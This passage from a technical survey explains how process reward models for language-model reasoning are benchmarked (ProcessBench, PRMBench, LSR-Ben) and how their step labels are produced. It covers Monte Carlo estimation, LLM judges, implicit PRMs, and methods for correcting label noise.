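Most of the evidence in the previous section comes from tests in which a reward model chooses among finished solutions and a program checks the chosen answer. A developer can also test a PRM's step scores directly by seeing whether they identify the first wrong step in a solution.

One attempt at the cookie problem goes wrong at 8 × 12 = 86. In best-of-N, a PRM succeeds if it gives the top score to any solution whose final answer is 6. To pass the step-level test, it must accept 4 × 2 = 8 and reject 8 × 12 = 86. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats these as different properties and recommends reporting a step-level score alongside final-answer accuracy.

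### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve Qwen and Llama models. It has 400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions from each dataset reach the right final answer. Some models split their text into many fragments and others into a few long paragraphs, so the team had one of the twelve, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, redraw the step boundaries.

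Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the solution correct if they found no error. They ignored everything after the first error, because it is unclear how to judge a later step like 86 ÷ 16 ≈ 5.4, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Three people judged each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. The team kept a solution only if three annotators gave the same verdict. This rule removed about 30% of the solutions, probably including many of the hardest to judge.

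A PRM's verdict is the first step that it classes as wrong. If there is none, it has accepted the solution. The benchmark combines two accuracies. The first, $a_{\text{faulty}}$, is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds exactly the right step. The second, $a_{\text{sound}}$, is the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{faulty}}\, a_{\text{sound}}}{a_{\text{faulty}} + a_{\text{sound}}}$$

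On Omni-MATH, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K got 29.8% of the faulty solutions and 86.1% of the sound ones right:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 29.8 \times 86.1}{29.8 + 86.1} = 44.3$$

The ordinary average would be 58.0. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure, so a PRM can't do well by accepting nearly everything. If it accepted every solution, its ordinary average would be 50 and its F1 score 0.

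When ProcessBench appeared, five public PRMs had average F1 scores between 26.6 and 42.1 across its four datasets. The model trained on PRM800K averaged 56.5, and OpenAI's o1-mini, prompted to find the error, averaged 87.9. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team, which had also created ProcessBench, released PRMs with 7 and 72 billion parameters that averaged 73.5 and 78.3. These two had some advantage because Qwen models wrote about two thirds of ProcessBench's solutions and all of the solutions used to train the two PRMs.

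### PRMBench

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) groups solutions by the kind of fault they contain, which ProcessBench doesn't record. It has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories. For eight of the categories, GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K so that each contained a particular kind of fault. For the ninth, which has no faults, another model wrote alternative correct solutions.

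| Category | What the PRM has to do | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Flag steps that add nothing | 80.2 | 50.4 |
| Circular logic | Flag reasoning that returns to an earlier step | 81.7 | 58.8 |
| Empirical soundness | Flag claims that contradict known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Step consistency | Flag steps that contradict other steps | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| Domain consistency | Flag a rule that is valid only elsewhere | 81.3 | 72.2 |
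| Confidence | Flag false claims made with great certainty | 86.1 | 78.6 |
| Prerequisites | Flag missing conditions or assumptions | 81.6 | 60.3 |
| Deception | Flag statements subtly altered to be false | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Several solutions | Accept different correct solutions | 96.2 | 99.4 |

PRMBench scores the verdict on every step using the usual F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For wrong steps, precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the PRM flags. A second F1 covers correct steps, and the final score is a weighted sum of the two. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) weights them equally and leaves out models trained on PRM800K, the source of the test solutions.

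On average, about 2 of a solution's 13 steps are wrong. A PRM that accepted every step would have an F1 of about 91 for correct steps and 0 for wrong ones, for a final score of about 46 if the two are weighted equally. Math-Shepherd, a widely used open PRM, scored 47.0. ReasonEval-7B scored about 60, but it recognized only 21% of wrong steps, compared with 96% of correct ones. The best models in the 2025 comparison scored 68.8 overall, and people scored 83.8.

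Some of the shortfall comes from the benchmark's definitions. A PRM trained to treat true but useless steps as good is not meant to flag redundancy. In one example, the solver needs a product of sines but uses the formula for a sum of sines. PRMBench marks the step stating this formula as an error, although the formula is true. The low scores on redundancy and circular logic are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than the low score on missing conditions.

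### What best-of-N leaves out

Right answers reached through wrong steps are more common on harder problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with right answers, annotators found an error in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the Qwen team's account of building its PRMs, explains how this distorts best-of-N. Suppose every sampled solution ending in 6 cookies contains the two cancelling errors from the previous section. A PRM that misses the errors can pick one of these solutions and get credit for a right answer, while a PRM that detects them may score a solution with a wrong answer higher and lose the point.

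The table compares the two tests. The best-of-8 column gives average accuracy over seven problem sets, with solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The last column pools the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step, and gives the share in which the PRM found that step.

| Scorer | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench F1 | Error found despite right answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
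| Majority voting | 66.2 | – | – |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 31.5 | 14 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8 | 42.1 | 17 |
| Qwen 7B trained on PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 68.9 | 38.9 | – |

The first three PRMs have nearly the same best-of-8 scores, all below voting, but their F1 scores range from 31.5 to 56.5. The ORM chooses solutions nearly as well as the best PRM, although its F1 score is half as high. Best-of-8 scores still give some indication of error detection, since the two PRMs with the highest F1 scores are also the best at choosing solutions.

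Zhang and colleagues compared eleven PRMs, and only their own two found the error in more than half of the 521 solutions. This measure is strict because a PRM that flags a step too early counts as failing, even though its low score would still push the solution down the ranking.

If a developer combines step scores by multiplying them or taking the minimum, the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank. For four of the open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of responses. In an eight-step solution, chance alone would put it there 12.5% of the time. The final step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were acting largely as ORMs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning PRMs to do well in best-of-N. They didn't test this explanation, and training labels derived from final answers could have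 had the same effect.

Song and colleagues also compared the two kinds of test and found a rank correlation of −0.05 between PRMBench scores and best-of-8 accuracy across seven PRMs. Math-Shepherd had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven and the second-best accuracy. But the seven accuracies were within 2.4 points of one another, so small chance differences could have reordered them.

### Joining step scores

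The rule that combines the step scores can decide which solution wins. Suppose solution A has four steps and solution B has three.

| Rule | A: 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | B: 0.99, 0.99, 0.85 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.815 | 0.833 | B |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.85 | A |

B wins under the product rule because it has fewer steps. If two of A's steps were merged into one that also scored 0.95, A's product would be 0.857 and A would win, even though the mathematics would be the same. The last-score rule depends on where the doubtful step comes. If B's 0.85 came first instead of last, B would win under that rule, but its product and minimum would not change.

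The best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score estimates whether a step is correct, the product or the minimum makes sense. But many PRMs are trained with Monte Carlo estimation, which labels a step by how often new continuations from it reach the right answer, so their scores predict the final result. A correct solution to a hard problem might score 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, because half of the continuations from its early steps fail. The product is only 0.25, even though the last score predicts a right answer with certainty.

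Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend the last score for PRMs trained this way, but their results only partly support this. The last score was best for a PRM they trained themselves on Math-Shepherd's data, whereas the original Math-Shepherd PRM and two others built by a similar method did better with the product or the minimum.

The rule for turning step scores into a single response score can also change which PRM looks better. In best-of-8, Skywork-PRM-7B beat the Qwen model trained on PRM800K by 65.6% to 64.7% when the last step's score was used, but lost by 64.6% to 65.6% when the minimum was used. A best-of-N result is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer reports the rule.

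### Every step or the first error

PRMBench scores the verdict on every step, whereas ProcessBench requires the exact position of the first error. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, applied both kinds of scoring to the same solutions.

They built the solutions so that the position of the error was certain. First, they verified a correct chain of reasoning with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They then corrupted one step, and for most error types the prover confirmed that the new conclusion did not follow from the steps before it. The prover recomputed all later steps from the false result, much as 8 × 12 = 86 leads to 5.4 cookies each. They translated both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background.

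Five language models judged 100 of these solutions, each seven to ten steps long. The last column shows the share of first errors that a model would locate if the error were in the fifth step and the model's verdicts on the steps were independent.

| Judge | Steps judged correctly (%) | First error located (%) | Expected from step accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1 | 82.5 | 74 |
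| GPT-5 | 86.6 | 57.5 | 49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2 | 10.3 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8 | 33.3 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.9 | 16.0 | 3 |

Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error involves more than ordinary step classification. The gap between the first two columns of figures doesn't establish this. To locate an error in step five, a model must judge five steps correctly, accepting the first four and rejecting the fifth. If its accuracy on single steps is $a$, its expected accuracy at locating the error is $a^5$, and every judge matched or exceeded its expected figure. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 provide better evidence, because they judged single steps about equally well but DeepSeek located three times as many first errors.

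Chi and Wang used the same method to produce training data for a PRM built from Llama 3.1 8B, and average best-of-8 accuracy on seven logic benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 59.1%. Again, a PRM that helped to choose answers was poor at finding errors. On ProcessBench, training on 20,000 examples raised the model's F1 score from 4.1 to 19.2, still below the scores of all the public PRMs in the original comparison.

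For tool use, *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides human labels for 8,509 steps in 1,000 attempts at tasks such as web research and customer service. As in PRM800K, some steps are labeled neutral, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing. After a mistake, all later steps that depend on it are also labeled wrong until the policy corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The share of correct steps can make a weak policy look better than it is. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on difficult tasks and so avoided further mistakes.

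### Outside mathematics

Nearly all open PRMs were trained on mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether their skill transfers to other subjects, using 3,595 solutions written by fifteen language models to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first error in each solution, then read one another's reasons when they disagreed. The scoring is the same as in ProcessBench.

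Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which has an F1 score of 78.3 on ProcessBench, averaged 37.4 over the nine subjects. It scored about 36 on deductive, inductive and mixed logic, 49.4 on reasoning by analogy and only 8.5 on abductive reasoning, which infers the cause of an observation. Its science scores ranged from 33.6 in biology to 48.7 in physics.

Solutions in LSR-Ben average about 14 steps, twice as many as in ProcessBench, which makes errors harder to locate exactly. This affects every scorer, but general language models used without extended reasoning lost about 20 to 30 points between the benchmarks, while the PRM lost 41, so part of the PRM's drop probably reflects its mathematical training. VersaPRM, an 8-billion-parameter PRM whose training data also covers other subjects, averaged 34.1, close to a mathematical PRM nine times its size, and scored 40.0 on abductive reasoning.

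Results are more favorable on an extension of PRMBench, where the same 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.7 on biology and 71.4 on chemistry, compared with 68.2 on mathematics. Five of the twelve other PRMs tested scored lower in both sciences than in mathematics. The solutions in this extension are half as long, GPT-4o inserted the errors, and PRMs get credit for each step. How well a PRM appears to transfer thus depends on how precisely it has to locate an error and whether the error arose naturally.

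### General models as judges

Sun and colleagues also prompted general language models to find the first error, with and without extended reasoning before answering. The table gives their F1 scores.

| Scorer | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, with reasoning | 84.4 | 64.4 |
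| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 73.6 | 32.5 |

In mathematics, the best PRM scores close to these judges and higher than GPT-5.5 does without reasoning. In science and logic, all three large judges score far higher than the best PRM. On ProcessBench, Qwen3-4B matches the 7-billion-parameter PRM when it uses reasoning, but it has to write out an analysis for every solution. On LSR-Ben, reasoning adds only 3 points to Qwen3-4B's score but 9 to GPT-5.5's.

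Training a dedicated PRM can still be worthwhile, despite the advantage of the large judges. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared a PRM trained without human labels with its own base model used as a judge. The PRM's F1 score was 8.5 to 13.3 points higher on each of ProcessBench's four parts. Dedicated PRMs also do better at choosing solutions than at finding errors outside mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 test, the 7-billion-parameter PRM matched QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that compared solutions in pairs, at 67.6%.

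PRMs tend to miss errors more often than judges do, but they flag correct steps less often. On LSR-Ben's faulty solutions, the four best PRMs missed the first error 53% of the time and flagged an earlier step 23% of the time. For the four best judges, the figures were 27% and 29%. PRMs were weakest on errors of outside knowledge, such as a false claim about biology, and missed 67% of them. Sun and colleagues suggest combining PRMs and judges.

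GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the marked error in 42% of the faulty solutions. Some of these flags may mark real errors that the annotators, who had bachelor's degrees, overlooked. As judges improve, mistakes in the human labels account for a larger share of their apparent errors. In Fan and colleagues' tool-use benchmark, however, people agreed with one another on 89% of the steps, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the final human labels on only 67% to 72%. The language models tested on that benchmark called too many steps correct and often confused neutral steps with wrong ones.

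ProcessBench may also have become too easy for judges, because its solutions come from open models of 2024 and earlier. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses frontier models' answers to recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. Mistakes in these answers can be subtler, and there may be no answer key. The benchmark counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong.

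## Labelling steps without human annotators

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on 800,000 human judgements, all about mathematics. Many later PRMs learn from step labels that a program or a language model produces. These labels are much cheaper, but they don't always measure whether a step is correct.

### Sampling continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and measured that potential by Monte Carlo estimation. The method needs problems with known answers and a language model, the completer, that can continue a half-finished solution. It works as follows:

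1. A policy writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step, the completer receives the problem and the solution up to that step, and writes *N* separate continuations. *Math-Shepherd* used *N* = 8.
3. A program counts the continuations that reach the known answer. Call this number *K*.
4. The count becomes the step's label, in one of two forms:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{K}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{hard label} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

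*Math-Shepherd* labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems, and trained its PRM on the hard labels. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labelled 128,000 solutions containing about a million steps, which takes about eight million continuations.

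### Correctness and value

Suppose a solver takes a valid first step on an olympiad problem, but the problem is so hard that only one of eight continuations reaches the right answer. Another solver writes 8 × 12 = 86 in the cookie problem, but three of eight continuations correct the product to 96 and reach the right answer, 6.

| Step | Correct? | Successful continuations | Soft label | Hard label |
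|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid step on a hard problem | Yes | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 8 × 12 = 86 | No | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |

The wrong step gets a higher soft label than the correct one, and both get the same hard label. A different threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to accept the correct step also accepts the wrong one.

As estimates of the chance of success, however, both soft labels are reasonable. In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the reward that a policy can expect from its current position. Here, the value of a partial solution is the probability that a policy $\pi$ will complete it with the right answer:

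$$V^{\pi}(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = P(z = 1 \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest})$$

A step's correctness depends only on the problem and the steps so far, but its value also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is and which policy completes the solution. A stronger completer would solve the olympiad problem more often, but it would also correct the 86 more often, so it doesn't necessarily produce better correctness labels. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven Qwen completers with the human labels in PRM800K. The labels agreed on 61% to 67% of steps, and on only 63% for the largest completer, which has 32 billion parameters.

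Chance adds further errors. If the completer has a one in eight chance of success from a correct step, eight continuations all fail 34% of the time, and the step gets a hard label of 0. More continuations make this error rarer, but they also make wrong steps more likely to get a hard label of 1. If the completer repairs a wrong step 5% of the time, the step gets a hard label of 1 in 34% of cases with eight continuations and in 96% with 64.

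The ORM in Uesato and colleagues' study also estimated value, since it predicted after each step whether the solution would end in the right answer. Each step's label came from the one continuation that the policy had written. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate the same kind of quantity from eight continuations, so they are less noisy, but they still don't measure whether the step is correct.

### Monte Carlo, judge and human labels

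Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from different sources. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation and once by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check each step. They also trained on PRM800K's human labels and on *Math-Shepherd*'s public data. The last three columns show F1 scores for finding the first error, on all of ProcessBench and on its easiest and hardest parts.

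| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench | GSM8K part | Omni-MATH part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| LLM judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

The Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels, the judge's labels and the human labels rank in opposite orders on best-of-8 and ProcessBench. The difference between value and correctness can explain this, because best-of-8 counts right final answers, which value predicts, whereas ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the wrong step.

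The two notions nearly coincide on easy problems, because a completer can usually solve them from any correct step. This fits the results on GSM8K, where the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels did best. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on those labels accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95%. A gap like this would be expected if Monte Carlo estimation marks correct steps on hard problems as wrong.

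The best-of-8 results are weak evidence for any source of labels, because these three PRMs score within a point of each other and all fall below majority voting, which scores 66.2%. The human labels also cover different problems and solutions from the other two sets. The fairest comparison is between the Monte Carlo and judge labels, which cover the same 860,000 solutions. The PRM trained on the judge's labels was 0.6 points worse at choosing answers and 6.4 points better at finding errors.

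### Keeping the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources in a consensus filter, which kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first error was. In the cookie example, 8 × 12 = 86 is labelled correct by the Monte Carlo method because three continuations still reached the right answer. If the judge catches the error, the filter discards the solution. It also discards a sound solution if the judge accepts every step but one step had no successful continuations.

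The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. Training on them gave a much higher ProcessBench score than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy barely changed. The filter makes value-based labels better reflect whether a step is correct, but it can't remove errors that appear in both sets of labels. It probably also discards a larger share of hard problems, where correct steps often have no successful continuations.

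In a larger experiment, the filter reduced three million solutions to 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels worked about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. A soft label of 0.125 on a correct step trains the PRM to give that step a low score, even though both sources accept it. Raising the threshold for a positive label above one success in eight made results worse, both for choosing answers and for finding errors.

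The Qwen team trained its released PRMs on filtered data with hard labels. These PRMs find errors much better than the PRM trained on human labels, but they also had far more training data.

Multiplying step scores, which suits a PRM that estimates correctness, makes little sense for values. A value already covers the whole solution, and it equals the average value after the next step:

$$V^{\pi}(x, s_1, \dots, s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1} \sim \pi}\big[V^{\pi}(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t+1})\big]$$

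Successive values are therefore updated forecasts of one event. Multiplying them counts the same risk several times, as multiplying Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts for Saturday's weather would. Zhang and colleagues recommend the last score because it draws on the most information. But after the last step there is nothing left to sample, so the label records only whether the answer is right, and choosing solutions by this score means using the PRM as an ORM.

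### Step scores from outcome labels

Monte Carlo estimation samples continuations from every step. An implicit PRM needs only one outcome label per solution. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model whose score for a whole response is the implicit reward from DPO, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and each step's reward is its share of that sum:

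$$r_t = \beta \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{step } t} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The rewards of the first *t* steps add up to a kind of average over all the ways in which the starting policy might continue:

$$r_1 + \dots + r_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_t)}\Big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

With a large $\beta$, this is close to the plain average of the final scores, as in a soft label, while a small $\beta$ gives most of the weight to high-scoring continuations, as in a hard label. An implicit PRM therefore estimates a form of value without sampling any continuations. The equation holds for any $\pi$, even a badly trained one, because $r(x,y)$ is the model's own final score, so the step scores can only be useful if the model scores finished solutions accurately.

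*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* reports that implicit PRMs outperformed the baselines on MATH and took fewer resources to develop. Adding responses helped more than adding problems. Also training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels brought no further improvement, perhaps because those labels estimate much the same quantity the model had already learned from outcomes.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses "implicit PRM" more broadly, for any method that infers step rewards without step labels. One of its examples, *FreePRM* (2025), aims to judge whether each step is correct, but starts by giving every step the outcome label of its solution. A correct first step is therefore labelled incorrect if the final answer is wrong. To limit the effect of such wrong labels, the model can assign part of its probability to a third option, a buffer, besides "correct" and "incorrect".

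Ordinary reward models can also learn to score unfinished text. Their training loss covers only the score at the last token, so the earlier scores are mostly noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\sum_{k<K} \big(r_k - r_K\big)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(r_{k-1} - r_k\big)^2$$

Here $r_k$ is the score after token *k*, and $r_K$ is the final score. The first term pulls every earlier score towards the final one, and the second pulls each score towards the next. Training treats the later score in each difference as fixed, so the final score doesn't move to match the earlier ones. A partial response doesn't determine its ending, so the model minimises the squared error by predicting the average final score over the endings in its training data.

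A standard reward model built on Qwen3-32B picked the better of two responses 60% of the time when it saw only the first half of each. The added terms raised this to 89% without lowering accuracy on full responses. In one example, a response listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered over the later, correct numbers.

Nikulkov also trained a Llama 3.1 8B version on mathematical solutions with outcome labels. It scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, slightly above two implicit PRMs trained on the same data (43.2 and 42.8) but far below the Qwen team's PRMs. According to the paper, the scores capture the expected final outcome and not the intrinsic quality of the text so far, so the method estimates value.

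### How reliable a value estimate is

A soft label of 3/8 is only an estimate, and another eight continuations might give 1/8 or 5/8. In Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the PRM therefore predicts two numbers for each step: the probability of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which expresses how certain that probability is. Together they define a Beta distribution, a bell-shaped or flatter curve between 0 and 1, with standard deviation

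$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa + 1}}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the standard deviation is 0.29 at $\kappa = 2$ and 0.05 at $\kappa = 100$. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, which in this study is the number of successes among 16 continuations. At $\kappa = 2$, every count from 0 to 16 has the same probability, about 6%. At $\kappa = 100$, the probability is 18% for eight successes and 0.05% for one. A confident prediction therefore has a lower loss when the count is close to it and a much higher loss when the count is far off.

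The experiments used mathematical problems with images. When choosing among 16 solutions, the new PRM scored 1.3 to 3.4 points higher on average than a standard PRM trained on the same counts, depending on the base model. Its selection rule subtracted a penalty for each uncertain step, so the gain reflects both the new training and the new rule.

Li and colleagues also used the certainty estimates to save computation. Their procedure starts with a few solutions and stops if the top solution's pessimistic score is higher than every other solution's optimistic score. Otherwise, it picks another promising solution and writes new continuations from just before a doubtful step. This used up to 33.6% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 solutions, with higher accuracy. The PRM still estimates the probability of reaching a correct answer from a step, rather than whether the step itself is correct.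 If six of 16 continuations reach the correct answer despite a wrong step, the PRM can give a success probability near 0.375 with high certainty, without any sign that the step is wrong.

### Correcting the counts

Xie and colleagues aim to label steps by correctness and still start from Monte Carlo estimation. They treat its mistakes as two kinds of label noise: false positives, which are wrong steps with a successful continuation, and false negatives, which are correct steps whose continuations all fail.

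To remove false positives, a language model reads each successful continuation and counts it as a failure for the step in question if it explicitly revises that step. In the cookie example, all three successes depended on correcting 86 to 96, so the count falls to zero and the hard label becomes 0. With the completer that produced the training data, this filter raised agreement with human labels from 66.5% to 69.3%, which still left nearly a third of the labels wrong.

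False negatives are harder to remove this way, because a failed continuation is not evidence that the earlier step was correct. The team instead trained a PRM on the corrected labels and compared its scores with them. They replaced a label with the PRM's score when the two differed by more than 0.3. They then retrained the PRM and repeated the procedure with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.1.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 (%) |
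|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 30.4 | 71.5 |
| After removing self-corrected successes | 44.3 | 74.7 |
| After repeated relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9 |

Here, better error detection came with better choices among solutions, although final accuracy only matched majority voting, at 75.8%. Relabelling depends on the PRM being correct more often than the labels it replaces. If the PRM has learned a systematic error, another round can spread that error to more labels.

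The two kinds of noise also appear in individual scores. In a solution that looks for the prime factors of 10,101, one step wrongly treats 481 (13 × 37) as prime. The PRM trained on plain Monte Carlo labels gave this step 89 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 36. In another solution, a step correctly converts the base-3 number 212 to 23. The Monte Carlo PRM gave it 40, and the final PRM gave it 89.

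### Labels from a planner

In a planning problem, software can label each step exactly. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* uses puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares, and tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A formal language defines which actions are possible and what they change. At each position, a program samples several actions, and a planner that always finds a shortest solution assigns each one a reward:

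- 0 for an action that the rules don't allow
- 0.25 for an action that makes the goal unreachable, such as pushing a box into a corner
- 0.5 for an action that requires returning to an earlier position
- 0.75 for a valid action that isn't part of any shortest solution
- 1 for an action on a shortest solution

The program then makes an optimal move and repeats the process. Templates turn the actions into sentences. The dataset has about 985,000 steps from 14,714 problems in eleven domains, and labelling them needed no GPUs.

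These rewards mix validity and value. Whether a reward is 0 depends on whether the step is valid, and the higher levels measure progress towards the goal. Progress is a form of value, but it describes what a perfect solver could do from that position, so it doesn't depend on a particular policy's ability.

Adding the planning data to *Math-Shepherd*'s data raised a Qwen PRM's ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.0. On five subjects outside mathematics, its average F1 score rose from 4.6 to 18.4. The benefit in mathematics was smaller when the original labels were better. With PRM800K, the ProcessBench score rose from 60.6 to 62.9, and fine-tuning the Qwen team's finished PRM raised its score from 73.5 to 73.6. Planning data is therefore most useful as a supplement to noisy labels or for subjects that mathematical data doesn't cover.

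### No labels and no answer key

All the methods for mathematics so far need known answers, at least to label outcomes. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* uses only a language model's own judgement. It inserts a plus sign after each step that it assumes to be correct and a minus sign after the supposed first error, then reads the probabilities that the language model gives to these signs. For a first error at step *j*, the score is

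$$S(j) = \log p^-_j + \sum_{t<j} \log p^+_t$$

where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step *t*. Suppose the model gives a plus a probability of 0.9 after the first step of the cookie solution, 0.4 after 8 × 12 = 86 and 0.5 after the last step. An error in the second step then has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. An error in the first step has probability 0.10, and an error in the third step and no error at all have 0.18 each.

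The method scores several solutions together in one long text, so earlier solutions and their proposed signs serve as examples for later ones. However, a text in which every solution has its error marked at the same position looks consistent and gets a high score whatever the solutions contain. The team added a correction for this, then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to propose error positions with high joint scores. The trained PRM judges each solution separately.

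The language model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the solutions came from PRM800K without their labels. The PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same language model when it scored each solution separately. In best-of-8 it reached 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for a PRM trained on the human labels in the same setup. But all ten PRMs in this comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

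The method explicitly targets correctness, but without an outside check it cannot distinguish correct steps from incorrect steps that the language model consistently judges correct.

### Making human labels go further

Some methods keep human labels but get more training signal from them. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write analyses of steps from PRM800K and kept those whose verdict matched the human label. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these analyses and then with DPO scored 70.4 on ProcessBench. It writes ten analyses per step, so it takes far more computation than a PRM that outputs a number directly.

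Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions that have only outcome labels. Their PRM tracks the probability $p_t$ that the reasoning after step *t* contains no unresolved error. For each step it predicts a break probability $a_t$, that the step spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability $b_t$, that the step fixes an earlier error:

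$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - a_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\, b_t$$

The calculation starts from $p_0 = 1$. If the first cookie step has a break probability of 0.02, $p_1$ is 0.98. If the second step, 8 × 12 = 86, has a break probability of 0.9 and a repair probability of 0, $p_2$ falls to about 0.10. If a third step corrects the 86 to 96, with a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.02, $p_3$ rises to about 0.82.

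Human labels train the intermediate probabilities directly. An outcome label directly trains only the last one, but that probability depends on every earlier break and repair in the reasoning, so the training signal also reaches the earlier steps. The target is whether the reasoning is correct as it currently stands, so a mistake the solver has since fixed no longer counts, and the difficulty of the remaining work doesn't matter.

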